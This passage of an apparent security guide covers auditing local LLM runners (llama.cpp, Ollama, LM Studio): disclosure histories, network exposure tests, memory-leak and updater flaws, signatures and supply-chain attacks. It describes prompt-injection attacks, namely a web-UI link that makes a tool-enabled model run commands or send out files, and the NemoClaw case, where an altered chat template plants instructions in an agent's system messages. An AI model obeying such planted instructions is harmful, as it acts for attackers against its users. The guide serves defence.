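This is one side's account, and it includes the maintainers' reasons only in the Android case. Closing a report about code that no longer exists is defensible, though apps that had copied the old code were still exposed. The handling of the server flaw is harder to excuse, because the code was current and the error was reproducible. Tokarev and Itach published their own patches for the five open flaws, and users who compile llama.cpp can apply them.

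Other flaws became public before they were fixed. Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) describes a January 2026 server flaw that let a negative number in a request make llama.cpp write outside its memory. Debian's *CVE-2026-18581* describes a crash in the chat-template parser and says the project had not yet responded to the report. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026) lists a flaw with a score of 8.1, a report date of 22 May 2026 and a deadline of 19 September, but gives no description, so users could not have checked for it.

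The project may since have stopped accepting private reports. *llama.cpp / GGML* says, without giving a date, that the private programme is "currently disabled" and that the project wants fixes submitted as public proposals. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, says that the project's security instructions asked for a public issue. This doesn't confirm the change, because the flaw Corona describes is in the web interface, and the older policy already sent such problems to the public list. Anyone reporting a new finding would need to check the current policy first.

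Corona's flaw is that a link to the server's web page can contain a message, which the page submits to the model as soon as the user opens the link. If the user has turned on tools and allowed them to run without confirmation, a malicious link could make the model run a command or send out a file. Starting the server with `--no-webui` protects against this, but a password doesn't if the browser has already stored it.

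#### An advisory without confirmation

On 15 May 2026, someone posted six alleged flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF readers to oss-security, a public mailing list for flaws in open-source software. *Security Advisory* (135266653, 2026) gives the same date for discovery and publication, and mentions no contact with the maintainers and no assigned CVE. The maintainers do not appear to have publicly confirmed the flaws, so an auditor has to judge the claims from the code.

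The advisory's findings vary in quality. The only one rated critical is that the loader sets no upper limit on the alignment, the value that determines the padding between tensors. According to the advisory, the resulting overflow happens on 32-bit systems, so it wouldn't affect a current laptop. Another is a complaint about the number types in a comparison with `SIZE_MAX` divided by the size of an entry. That comparison is the protective check from the worked example, so the finding is also evidence that llama.cpp now has that check.

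The C++ loader rejects a tensor with more than four dimensions, but the advisory reports that the reader in the Python package has no such limit and may try to read about 32 GB. *llama.cpp / GGML* also mentions a recent report of this missing check, though that may be the same advisory. The length and template checks for a GGUF file use the Python package, so if the claim is right, a malformed file could exhaust the laptop's memory during the inspection. That is a good reason to inspect unknown files inside the sandbox as well.

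### How fast an audit ages

An audit applies to one version, and llama.cpp changes many times a day. Its build number goes up with each change that the developers merge. Between b7446 on 17 December 2025 and b9445 on 1 June 2026:

(9,445 − 7,446) ÷ 166 days = 1,999 ÷ 166 ≈ 12 builds a day

The pace has increased since. Ollama moved to build b12257 in November 2026, at most 182 days after 1 June:

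(12,257 − 9,445) ÷ 182 days = 2,812 ÷ 182 ≈ 15 builds a day, or more

The server's use-after-free error entered the code on 21 December 2025 with build b7492, five months after Tokarev and Itach had sent their first report. Even a perfect audit of the server in early December could not have found it, and the audit's conclusion would have been out of date before the end of the month.

The number of builds overstates the problem somewhat, because most changes don't touch the loader. Many concern particular graphics processors or new models. In a copy of the source repository, an auditor can list only the changes to the files that read GGUF since the build that somebody reviewed:

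```shell
git log --oneline b9445..HEAD -- ggml/src/gguf.cpp src/llama-model-loader.cpp
```

If the list is short, the auditor can read each change and update the old audit. But the list leaves out changes to code in other files that these two depend on, such as the function that calculates a tensor's size.

Looking up a version in a database of flaws is quicker but less reliable. VulnCheck's record for the server flaw gives the affected range as b7492 to b9060. Build b9060 was the latest when the entry was written, but the flaw was still present in b9445, so a tool that compares only version numbers could wrongly report b9061 as safe. Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* lists the status of the Debian package as "undetermined". The numbering has also changed. llama.cpp tagged version 1.0.0 on 13 November 2026, according to *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), so an auditor may have to find out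 which build a version number refers to.

The person with the contracts can find the build with `llama-cli --version`, or in the release notes if the engine comes inside another application. They should use a current version and avoid the server options they don't need. Staying on an old build because someone audited it is usually worse, since its flaws are public and remain unfixed. A user who kept b7491 to avoid the server flaw would still have had the two loader overflows that the developers fixed in b7824 and b8146, and a downloaded weight file could have triggered either one.

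## Checking who can reach the runner over the network

An outsider can exploit a flaw in the runner's server only if they can send requests to the server. On a laptop, this depends mainly on the listening address, which is the network address where the server accepts connections.

### Addresses, ports and passwords

A server listening on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost or loopback, accepts connections only from the same machine. A server listening on 0.0.0.0 uses all of the machine's network interfaces, such as Wi-Fi, a network cable and a VPN, so any device that can reach the machine can connect unless a firewall blocks it. The port number identifies which server on the machine a connection is for.

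| Server | Default address | Port | Password | What opens it to other machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ollama | 127.0.0.1 | 11434 | no built-in option | `OLLAMA_HOST` |
| llama-server | 127.0.0.1 | 8080 | off unless the user sets `--api-key` | `--host` |
| LM Studio | 127.0.0.1 | 1234 | off unless the user turns it on | "Serve on Local Network" |

llama-server is the server program that comes with llama.cpp. Its values come from the August 2026 manual page, Debian's *llama-server*, and Ollama's address and port from the Ollama FAQ. LM Studio's server normally runs only after the user starts it.

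Cyera's researchers have described llama-server and Ollama as more exposed by default than they are. Tokarev and Itach write that llama-server is "typically bound to 0.0.0.0:8080". Many people may run it that way, but the default is 127.0.0.1. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) says that Ollama listens on all interfaces by default. Ollama's FAQ and a later article on Cyera's site contradict this. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) gives Ollama's default as 127.0.0.1. The mistake may come from containers, where a server has to listen on more than the container's loopback address to be reachable from outside.

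Neither server requires a password by default, as the researchers say. Anyone who can connect to Ollama can run prompts, read a model's system prompt and chat template, delete models, overwrite them with altered versions, or fill the disk with new ones. None of the functions Itach and Luz list returns another person's conversation. To read the contracts, an outsider would normally also need to exploit a flaw in the server.

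An exposed llama-server can be more dangerous if the user has turned on its experimental tools, which include ones for reading files and running shell commands. The manual warns against enabling these tools in untrusted environments.

### How a local server becomes reachable

The simplest way to expose a runner to the network is to change the address it listens on. Someone who sets `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0` to use their laptop's model from a tablet also lets every other device on the network use it. A home router usually blocks connections from the internet, but the setting stays in force when the laptop moves, so other guests on a hotel network may be able to connect.

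A container can have the same effect without any change to Ollama's settings. Docker's option `-p 11434:11434`, which appears in Ollama's own instructions, connects a port of the container to the same port on all of the laptop's interfaces. On Linux, Docker also writes its own firewall rules, so a block set up with the common firewall tool ufw may not apply. Adding the loopback address keeps the port private:

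```shell
docker run -d -p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434 ollama/ollama
```

Tunnels are harder to notice. A tunnel program such as ngrok runs on the laptop, opens an outgoing connection to a company's server and passes Ollama the requests that arrive at a public web address. Ollama still listens only on 127.0.0.1, so checking its listening address won't reveal the tunnel, although anyone who has the web address may be able to use Ollama. The commands in Ollama's FAQ for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel don't add a password. They also rewrite each request so that it appears to be addressed to `localhost`, which gets it past a check described below.

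A person who needs the model on a second computer can leave Ollama on 127.0.0.1 and connect through SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login. If the laptop accepts SSH logins, this command on the second computer makes the laptop's Ollama available there at port 11435:

```shell
ssh -N -L 11435:127.0.0.1:11434 name@192.168.1.20
```

llama-server can require a key instead, but the key and the contracts would cross the network unencrypted unless the user also sets up a certificate with the server's TLS options.

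### Bleeding Llama

Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) is the best-known example of what an outsider can do with an open server. Cyera found this vulnerability, which has a severity score of 9.1, in the Ollama code that creates a model from an uploaded GGUF file.

1. Someone uploads a GGUF file whose header declares a tensor much larger than the data in the file.
2. They ask Ollama to make a new model from it with a different number type.
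3. Ollama multiplies the declared dimensions to find how many numbers to convert. It does not compare the result with the amount of data it has.
4. The conversion runs past the end of the tensor and continues through whatever is next to it in Ollama's memory.
5. Ollama saves everything it has converted as the weights of the new model.
6. Ollama can upload models to other servers, and it did not restrict the destination. The person sends the new model to a server of their own and extracts the copied memory.

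In Cyera's demonstration, the header declared a tensor of one million numbers. If each takes two bytes and the file really contains 1,000 of them, Ollama copies this much foreign memory:

(1,000,000 − 1,000) × 2 bytes = 1,998,000 bytes, or about 2 MB

That is enough space for more than 600 pages of plain text, although much of the memory would hold other things.

Go's memory checks would normally stop such a read, but Ollama bypassed them here with the `unsafe` package. The fix compares the declared number of elements with the real size of the data before the conversion starts.

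In the demonstration, three people chatted with a model on one Ollama server, and the copied memory contained their prompts, system prompts and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that programs receive when they start, and they often include passwords for online services. If a coding agent uses the server, the files the agent reads and the output of its commands pass through the same memory. A contract that Ollama had just summarised could therefore have leaked even if the laptop had no malicious model on it and its owner took no action.

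With the default address, an outsider could not have started this attack directly. The person with the contracts could still have triggered the faulty read by converting a malicious GGUF file in an old version of Ollama. The copied memory would then have ended up in a model on the same disk, and would have left the laptop only if they uploaded that model.

### A fix without a security notice

Ollama fixed the flaw long before most users could have heard of it. These are the main dates in 2026:

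- 2 February: Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama.
- 25 February: Ollama acknowledges it, shares a proposed fix and asks Cyera to request a CVE identifier itself.
- 26 February: Cyera's researcher warns Ollama that users won't know the update is urgent unless the release is marked as a security fix.
- 2 March: Cyera asks MITRE for a CVE identifier and gets no decision for eight weeks.
- 28 April: Echo, another organisation that can assign CVE identifiers, assigns one.
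- 1 May: the CVE becomes public, by Cyera's account. The record at GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, gives 4 May.
- 2 May: Cyera publishes its technical report.

Version 0.17.1 contained the fix. The version's release notes did not mention a security problem, according to the website Live in the Future. The website isn't a strong source for this claim, but Cyera's warning of 26 February is consistent with it.

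The site also counts 86 days in which scanners that search for CVE numbers could not detect the flaw. That count starts on the day of Cyera's report, when no fix existed and a public notice would mostly have helped attackers. The delay that Ollama could have avoided began when it released the fix. If that was on 25 February, the earliest likely date, the avoidable delay lasted 65 days, until 1 May.

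During those weeks, an attacker who read the changes to Ollama's public source code could see a new check on tensor sizes and work out what had been possible without it. A user who saw an ordinary update had no reason to install it that day. Laptops were probably the smaller problem, since Ollama's automatic updates on macOS and Windows need only a restart. Servers open to the internet are likely to run Ollama either directly on Linux, where someone has to run the install script again, or in a container, where someone has to fetch a new image.

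Even CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, seems to have missed the fix. On 22 April, its note *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) described a flaw in the same conversion code, with the same missing check and the same way of getting the data out. CERT/CC wrote that it could not reach Ollama and that no patch was available. The note has a different identifier, CVE-2026-5757, and doesn't mention Cyera's report. It describes writing outside the buffer as well as reading, so the two flaws may not be identical, but they are probably the same bug. If so, Ollama had written a patch about eight weeks before CERT/CC said none was available.

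CERT/CC contacted Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera did, about a flaw that Jeremy Brown had found with the help of AI and reported. Two reports of nearly the same problem within a week are a sign that others could have found it too, without reporting it.

In a separate advisory, Cyera recommends that anyone whose Ollama server was open to the internet replace the passwords and keys that were in its memory. Installing the update doesn't undo an earlier leak. The person with the contracts needs to do this only if their server was reachable from outside while it ran an old version.

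### llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp has a second, optional server that can be reached over a network. Its RPC server (for remote procedure call) lends a computer's processor or graphics card to llama.cpp on another machine, so that several computers can share a model too large for any one of them. The machine that runs the model sends tensors and instructions for calculating with them, and the RPC server carries these out. It has to do what the other machine asks, so a missing check in this code is open to everyone who can connect.

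CVE-2026-137567, from November 2026, is a flaw in this RPC server. The RPC server is a separate program that the user has to start, so the flaw doesn't affect someone who only runs llama-server or an application such as LM Studio on one laptop. People who combine several machines should update all of them and connect them through a network that no other device can join. The password option in llama-server does not protect the RPC server.

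### Requests from a web page

Listening only on 127.0.0.1 keeps out other machines, but a website's code runs in the user's browser, which is on the same machine, and can try to send requests to local servers. Browsers limit this with the same-origin policy, which lets a page read responses only from its own origin (the same protocol, host name and port) unless another server gives permission.

Ollama gives this permission by default only to pages served from the machine itself. llama-server is more generous. According to the August 2026 manual, it accepts requests from any website unless the user has turned on tools, in which case it limits them to localhost. A page in another browser tab could therefore send prompts to a llama-server that listens only locally, and read the answers. It could not open the contracts this way, but it could use the model and try to exploit flaws in the server.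 Two options close this gap:

```shell
llama-server -m model.gguf --cors-origins localhost --api-key-file key.txt
```

An attacker can try to get around the same-origin policy with DNS rebinding. The attacker owns a domain name that first points to the attacker's web server, and the browser loads a page from there. The attacker then changes the name's address to 127.0.0.1. The page's next request to that name goes to the laptop's own server, and the browser allows it because the name has not changed.

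The server can still detect the trick, because each request includes the host name the browser requested. Ollama rejects requests whose host name isn't local. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) quotes a security specialist who says that Ollama added protection against this kind of attack in 2024, after an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-28224.

However, Ollama skips the host-name check when it listens on any address other than loopback. Itach and Luz found that this made NemoClaw vulnerable. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's tool for running the agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox, and can use a model in Ollama on the same computer. The sandbox is a Docker container, which cannot reach the computer's 127.0.0.1, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0. During installation it printed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which would lead most people to think that only their own machine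 could connect.

A single visit to a malicious website was then enough to give an attacker full control of Ollama. The researchers first considered adding a hidden system prompt to the model, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the model's. They instead changed the chat template to add their instruction to every system message. In their demonstration, the agent answered a prompt normally before the user opened the web page. Afterward, the agent's next answer to the same prompt contained the researchers' marker. The instruction is stored with the model, so starting a new conversation doesn't remove it.

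In the NemoClaw attack, Ollama was open to the whole network, though the attack is often described as one on a local server. Any device on the same Wi-Fi could have done the same without a web page. If Ollama had used its default address, the host-name check would have blocked the rebinding attack.

NVIDIA released a fix on 25 August 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) gives the severity as 8.1 and lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected.

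The case also limits what an inspection of the downloaded file can show, since the attacker changes the template after Ollama has imported the model. Itach and Luz call the change invisible to the user. In normal use it is, but Ollama will print the template it currently uses, and the user can compare that with a copy saved after installation:

```shell
ollama show --template llama3.2
```

### Exposed, vulnerable and attacked servers

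In its writing on Bleeding Llama, Cyera puts the number of Ollama servers exposed to the internet at about 300,000. Neither its technical report nor its advisory explains who counted them, when or how. The advisory mentions Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, but only as a way for companies to find their own servers. The figure might be right, but nobody can check it from what Cyera has published.

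The number has also changed meaning in retelling. Cyera's report says the flaw is "potentially impacting" 300,000 servers, while The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) says it "likely impacts over 300,000". An exposed server, meaning one that answers requests from the internet, is vulnerable to Bleeding Llama only if it also runs a version before 0.17.1 and lets outsiders create models. The fixed version had probably been available for about two months when Cyera published, so some of the exposed servers must have had it. Cyera doesn't break the number down by version or report any server from which an attacker stole data with this flaw.

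Internet scans have further problems as a measure of risk. They usually count addresses, so a machine whose address changes may be counted twice. Some of the servers they count are researchers' decoys. The scans also don't count laptops with the default settings.

Decoys measure something else, namely what strangers try when they find a server. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on the security company's Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Most of them came from only two internet addresses:

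(49,955 + 30,514) ÷ 91,403 = 80,469 ÷ 91,403 ≈ 88%

Over eleven days from 28 December, these two addresses sent the decoys requests for more than 73 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Ollama doesn't run those models locally. GreyNoise concludes that the sender was looking for misconfigured proxy servers, which would pass requests on to a paid service at the owner's expense. The sender used harmless questions to find out which model answered. The most common was "hi", which the decoys received 32,716 times, followed by a question about the number of US states. Finding these questions in a server's log means that strangers can reach the server.

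GreyNoise calls the sender a professional attacker because both addresses have a long history of exploiting other flaws. That seems fair, but the attacker wanted free access to commercial models and showed no interest in anyone's documents.

The second campaign tried to make the decoys contact a server the sender chose, partly by asking Ollama to download a model from it. It came from 62 addresses in 27 countries and peaked at Christmas with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind it, so part of the total probably shouldn't be called attacks.

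| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 300,000 | Ollama servers exposed to the internet, by an unstated method | how many were vulnerable |
| 91,403 | sessions on GreyNoise's decoys | how many real servers anyone broke into |
| 2 | addresses behind 88% of those sessions | how many people used them |

GreyNoise's article doesn't give the number of decoys, so we can't calculate a rate per server from the total. The article and Akamai's decoy both show that strangers look for open Ollama servers and send them requests automatically. Anyone who opens a server to the internet should expect this, even if nobody is particularly interested in that server's owner.

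### A test from a second device

The person with the contracts can test their own laptop in about ten minutes, with a phone on the same Wi-Fi.

1. Start the runner and load a model, with no confidential document open.
2. List the addresses on which programs are listening. The first command is for a Mac and the second for Linux. On Windows, `netstat -ano` gives a similar list.

   ```shell
   sudo lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN
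   sudo ss -tlnp
   ```

An entry with `127.0.0.1` or `[::1]` means the runner accepts connections only from the laptop. An entry with `0.0.0.0`, `[::]` or `*` means it also accepts them from other machines. If the runner is in a container, its port may appear under Docker's name instead of its own.

3. Find the laptop's address in its Wi-Fi settings, for example 192.168.1.20.
4. Turn off mobile data on the phone and open `http://192.168.1.20:11434` in its browser. If Ollama is reachable, the page shows "Ollama is running". For llama-server, use port 8080, and for LM Studio, open `http://192.168.1.20:1234/v1/models`.
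5. If the phone can't connect, check that the test could have worked. In an empty folder on the laptop, start a small web server and open port 8000 from the phone:

   ```shell
   python3 -m http.server 8000 --bind 0.0.0.0
   ```

   The folder has to be empty because this server shows its contents to everyone on the network. Stop it afterwards with Ctrl+C.

If the phone can open port 8000 but not the runner's port, the runner is closed to that network. If it can open neither, the Wi-Fi may block connections between devices, or the laptop's firewall may be blocking both ports. In that case the test doesn't show whether other devices could reach the runner on a hotel's Wi-Fi, and the list from step 2 is better evidence. A firewall can also treat Python and the runner differently, so both results need to be compared with that list.

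The phone test can't detect a tunnel. To check for one, the user looks for programs such as `ngrok` or `cloudflared` among the running processes and, if one is there, opens its public address over mobile data.

If the runner is reachable, the user sets its address back to 127.0.0.1, restarts it and repeats the test. NemoClaw changed Ollama's address during its own installation, so it's worth testing again after installing any program that uses the runner.

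## Verifying the installed program and its updates

A clean review of llama.cpp's source code helps a user only if the program on their laptop was built from that source. Most users download a program that someone else compiled. An attacker could add code during compilation or replace the finished file. In the XZ and LiteLLM compromises, the published packages contained malicious code that was not in the public repositories.

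The program's own version number can't rule out tampering, because a tampered program could print the same one. llama.cpp reports a version, a build number and a commit, which is a recorded state of the source code. A commit message in GitCode's copy of the project gives the example `version: 0.1.0, build: 10360 (08c69e381)`. An auditor can use this line to identify which source to read.

### Hashes and signatures

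The weakest check compares the downloaded file's SHA-256 hash with a published one. Finding a different file with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so a match means the download is identical to the file the publisher hashed. This rules out a damaged download or an altered copy on a mirror site.

If the hash is on the same page as the file, however, someone who can replace one can usually replace both. Soph gives this reason in *Attest build provenance for release artifacts* for adding a stronger check to a tool that handles Git passwords. The tool's Linux users could download an archive and an unsigned list of hashes, but could not tell whether either came from the project.

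A publisher's signature closes this gap, because the publisher signs the file with a private key that doesn't have to be on the download server. An attacker who takes over the download page but not the key can't sign a replacement. The first of these commands checks an installed Mac application, and the second checks a Windows installer before the user runs it:

```shell
spctl -a -vv /Applications/Ollama.app
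```

```powershell
Get-AuthenticodeSignature .\OllamaSetup.exe | Format-List Status, SignerCertificate
```

When checking a program's signature, the user has to read the publisher's name as well as the result, since criminals can also obtain certificates. Even with the right name, a signature doesn't show which source code the publisher compiled, and an attacker who steals the publisher's signing key can sign malware with it.

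### Build records and reproducible builds

A signed build record links a file's hash to the repository, the commit and the automated build that produced it. GitHub calls such a record an artifact attestation and bases it on Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Slides from KTH, a Swedish university, explain the division of labour: Sigstore only signs and verifies, while GitHub creates the records and stores them. GitHub's command-line tool checks a downloaded file:

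```shell
gh attestation verify release-file.zip --repo ggml-org/llama.cpp
```

A similar command, `gh release verify-asset`, confirms only that a release includes a file with this hash. In *Automating Immutable GitHub Releases with Build Provenance*, Joshi tried the first command on a text file from a release, and it failed with a "404 Not Found" error because the file had no build record. This error doesn't show that a file is malicious.

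The check passes if at least one record for the file is valid, and GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) states that adding another record can't turn a pass into a failure. Developers who discover that a release is bad therefore can't warn users by adding a second record.

A build record also doesn't show that everything used in the build was clean. In Debian's *release.yml*, a February 2026 copy of llama.cpp's release instructions, the Mac build reuses compiled pieces from a cache and fetches some build tools by tag, such as `v6`. Tenki notes that a container image tag, unlike a hash, can later point to something else, and the same is true of tags in a source repository. If an attacker added code through the cache or a moved tag, the build record would still name llama.cpp's repository and the right commit.

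Reproducible builds are the strongest of these checks. Several people compile the same source with the same tools and get files that match bit for bit. If one build machine were hijacked, its file would differ from the others. This check would not detect malicious source code or a malicious compiler that everyone used.

Most builds of the same source don't match, even when nobody has tampered with them. Programs often contain their build date or the path of the build folder. By default, llama.cpp also adapts its code to the processor of the machine that compiles it, so two laptops can produce different programs from the same source. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though it still needs an explanation.

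Nix, a package system designed for repeatable builds, offers a practical version of this test for Ollama. A copy of the package definition at ORNL, a US national laboratory, contains a SHA-256 hash of the source code for version 0.14.3. If someone moved that version's tag to different code, a fresh download of the source would no longer match and the build would stop. A Nix user can install the package, which normally arrives ready-made, then compile it locally and compare the two:

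```shell
nix build nixpkgs#ollama
nix build nixpkgs#ollama --rebuild
```

### What the three runners offer

| Program | Hash | Publisher's signature | Signed build record | Reproducible build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| llama.cpp | on GitHub | none in the February 2026 Mac builds | none known | none known for the official files |
| Ollama | on GitHub | macOS and Windows | none known | none known for the official files |
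| LM Studio | none known | macOS, and the user should check the Windows installer | none known | outsiders can't attempt one |

GitHub itself calculates a hash for each release file and shows it next to the file. On recent Macs, llama.cpp may show an "adhoc" signature. The build tools add this automatically, and it doesn't identify a publisher.

llama.cpp has the weakest signatures of the three, but its users can avoid the release files altogether by compiling the program. In a copy of the source repository, these commands build the version that an auditor has reviewed:

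```shell
git checkout b12257
cmake -B build
cmake --build build --config Release
```

Linux users can also install a version compiled by their distribution. Debian builds llama.cpp from source and signs its package lists, so the user relies on Debian's maintainers and machines instead of the project's release files. But Debian's packages can fall behind the project's releases. In *Updates for llama.cpp and ggml* (2025), Debian's maintainer was about to upload build b6643 and reported that b6653, a day newer, failed to compile with the library version in Debian.

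Because LM Studio is closed source, its users have to rely on the signature, which should name the developer, Element Labs. LM Studio also downloads its engines separately, so checking the installer doesn't cover engines downloaded later.

### Applying the checks to weight files

On Hugging Face, a publisher can replace a file under the same name, as Mir2k did to add the poisoned chat templates. Each state of a repository has a commit hash, and the user can ask for exactly that state:

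```shell
hf download owner/model-GGUF model-Q4_K_M.gguf --revision COMMIT_HASH
```

Hugging Face also shows the SHA-256 hash of each large file, which the user can compare with the hash of the download. Together, these checks ensure that the laptop has the file somebody inspected, but they don't detect a file that was bad from the start.

Ollama has compared downloaded models with their hashes since version 0.0.11, according to Ollama's *Releases*. This catches damaged downloads, but a name in Ollama's library can later point to new content. For version 0.17.5, Ollama told users they might have to download the Qwen 3.5 models again, under the same names, to fix repetitive answers. Anyone who had inspected the first version would have had to inspect the new one too. `ollama list` shows a short ID taken from the model's hash, so users can record it and compare it after each download.

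Original developers often publish only safetensors files, and a GGUF conversion has a different hash, so the user can't verify it by comparing hashes. A GGUF file from the developer or from llama.cpp's own account is therefore preferable. In build b8468, the project changed its documentation to recommend its own "known-good quantizations" over those of other uploaders, according to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8468*. If only an unfamiliar uploader offers the right GGUF file, the user can convert the developer's safetensors files themselves.

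Model signing links a model to its publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, either with the publisher's own key or through Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log. A user who repeats the hashing can detect any change to the model and see which account signed it.

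NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. There seems to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face, and none of the three runners appears to check such signatures when it loads a file. A signature on the developer's safetensors files doesn't cover a GGUF conversion, so to benefit from signing, the person with the contracts would have to verify the original and then convert it. The signature would confirm whose model it was, but not whether its weights contain a trained-in trigger.

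### The Ollama updater that checked nothing

These checks apply only to the file examined, and an automatic updater can replace the program the next day. The updater then has to check the new installer's signature, because the user never sees the installer. Ollama's Windows updater did not check the signature.

The company Striga found CVE-2026-42248, a flaw in Ollama's updater, while auditing Ollama's source code. After downloading a new installer, the updater called a function to verify it. The Mac version of that function checked the signature, but the Windows version reported success without checking. Ollama would then run whatever it had downloaded the next time it started at login.

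The second flaw, CVE-2026-42249, was that the updater built the path for saving the file from a label in the server's response without checking the label. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so a label with several of these could make the updater save the file outside the download folder, anywhere the user has permission to write.

The Hacker News gives both flaws a severity of 7.7 and reports that with the first alone, an attacker's program would run, but the next genuine update would overwrite it. With both, the attacker could put the program in the Windows Startup folder, and Windows would run it at every login until somebody deleted it. The updater would have removed any file that failed the signature check, but no file ever failed. Windows wouldn't show a warning because the file lacked the mark that Windows gives to internet downloads.

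To exploit any of this, an attacker had to control the answer to Ollama's update request. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* lists three ways, from Striga's co-founder Bartłomiej Dmitruk:

- break into the servers that deliver the updates
- use existing access to the laptop to redirect Ollama to another server
- intercept the connection and present a forged certificate that the laptop accepts

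*Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) describes the attack as well within reach on hotel and conference Wi-Fi. That probably overstates the danger, because controlling the Wi-Fi doesn't give an attacker the forged certificate. An attacker who already has access to the laptop gains a good hiding place, but can often read the contracts anyway. The most serious case is a break-in at the update servers, since it could reach every Windows user who had left automatic updates on. A signature check exists mainly to protect users from such a break-in.

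#### From report to fix

Striga reported the flaws to Ollama's security contact address on 27 January 2026. According to Dmitruk, nobody replied from that address, and a maintainer, contacted personally, acknowledged the report once and then stopped replying. After five weeks, CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, took over the coordination. It assigned the CVE identifiers and published a warning on 29 April, 92 days after the first report. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026) states that the maintainers had provided no details of the flaws or the affected versions.

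Ollama's developers merged a fix on 11 May, 12 days after the warning. The timing suggests that publishing the warning prompted the fix, after three months of private messages had failed to. According to Hartmann, the updater now accepts only installers with a valid signature from "Ollama Inc." and checks that the file stays inside the download folder.

The fix is in version 0.23.3. LazyCat (2026), an app store that packages Ollama, lists a test version with the change on 12 May. Platform One's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a US Defense Department copy of Ollama's release notes, also lists the change under 0.23.3, described as "harden update flows" with no mention of a vulnerability. Neither Striga nor CERT Polska seems to have publicly confirmed that the fix works.

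As with llama.cpp's server flaw, a database lookup can wrongly report a version as safe. CERT Polska listed versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable and warned that others might be too. Striga found the same code in every release up to 0.22.0, and Hartmann extends the range to 0.23.2. But OSV's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), last changed on 12 August, still gives 0.17.5 as the last affected version.

Anyone who still has a Windows version before 0.23.3 should not use its updater to get the fix. It's safer to download the current installer by hand and check its signature before running it.

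As Hartmann describes it, the new check would accept an old installer that Ollama had signed, so someone who controlled the update server might be able to bring back a version with known flaws. The Update Framework, which KTH's slides list among the related projects, addresses this by signing version numbers and expiry dates along with the files.

### Updates on or off

An automatic update is a standing permission for the vendor, or anyone who takes over the vendor's update system, to run new code on the laptop. Ollama uses this permission often. Releasebot lists five releases from 29 October to 21 November 2026:

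23 days ÷ 4 intervals ≈ one release every 6 days

Someone who spent a weekend auditing one version would usually have a different program by the following weekend.

Turning updates off has its own risk, and it is hard to pick out the important updates from the release notes. Neither the Bleeding Llama fix nor the updater fix was labeled there as a security fix, so a person who updated only for security reasons would have skipped both.

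Leaving automatic updates on doesn't guarantee a current version. Ollama warned in the release notes for 0.17.4 that users on 0.17.1 would have to download the update manually. Until version 0.18.0, the "Reset to Defaults" button also switched off update downloads by mistake. Running `ollama --version` shows which version is installed.

In a 2024 GitHub request, users asked for a way to turn off updates, partly for security reasons. Ollama added one in version 0.17.1, the "Auto-download updates" setting. Hartmann reports that the program still checks for new versions when the setting is off, so an auditor may see that connection in a traffic capture. On Windows, a firewall rule for `ollama app.exe` blocks the updater but still lets `ollama.exe` download and run models.

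Briefly delaying updates is a reasonable compromise. The installer tool mise can ignore releases younger than a set age, such as 24 hours, according to pkgs-win. If attackers publish a malicious version, other people may discover it during that time. The delay also gives attackers an extra day to exploit any flaw that the new version fixes, but this risk is small for a laptop whose runner accepts no outside connections.

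The right update setting depends on how the person uses the runner. If it has no network access and opens only one model file they have already inspected, attackers can't exploit most new flaws in it, and the person can update by hand every month or so. If they often try new models, each download could exploit a flaw in an old loader, so they should keep automatic updates on or install updates by hand within a few days. After each update, they should repeat the network tests before opening the contracts again.

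## How the supply-chain risk compares with other free software

Delaying an update protects a user only if somebody else finds the malicious version first. In five well-known attacks on free software, discovery took between a few minutes and about a month. One attack was on a compression library that much of Linux depends on, and the other four were on AI software, though not on local runners. They are a good basis for judging what could happen to llama.cpp or Ollama.

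### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux, and many other programs use its library, liblzma. On 29 March 2024, the developer Andres Freund reported a backdoor in its two newest releases. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had been sending the project useful patches since 2021 and by 2023 was publishing its releases.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, considers whether someone had broken into the committer's computer, but finds this less likely because the committer had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Liguori (2024) points out in a reply, *Re*, that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key too. Checking the signature would therefore not have helped.

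The attacker put most of the backdoor in the public repository, in two compressed files that looked like samples for testing the decompressor. The line that turned those files into a program was only in the release archive, the package of source code that Linux distributions download and compile.

1. A distribution compiles XZ Utils from the release archive. The extra line in the build instructions unpacks a script from the test files.
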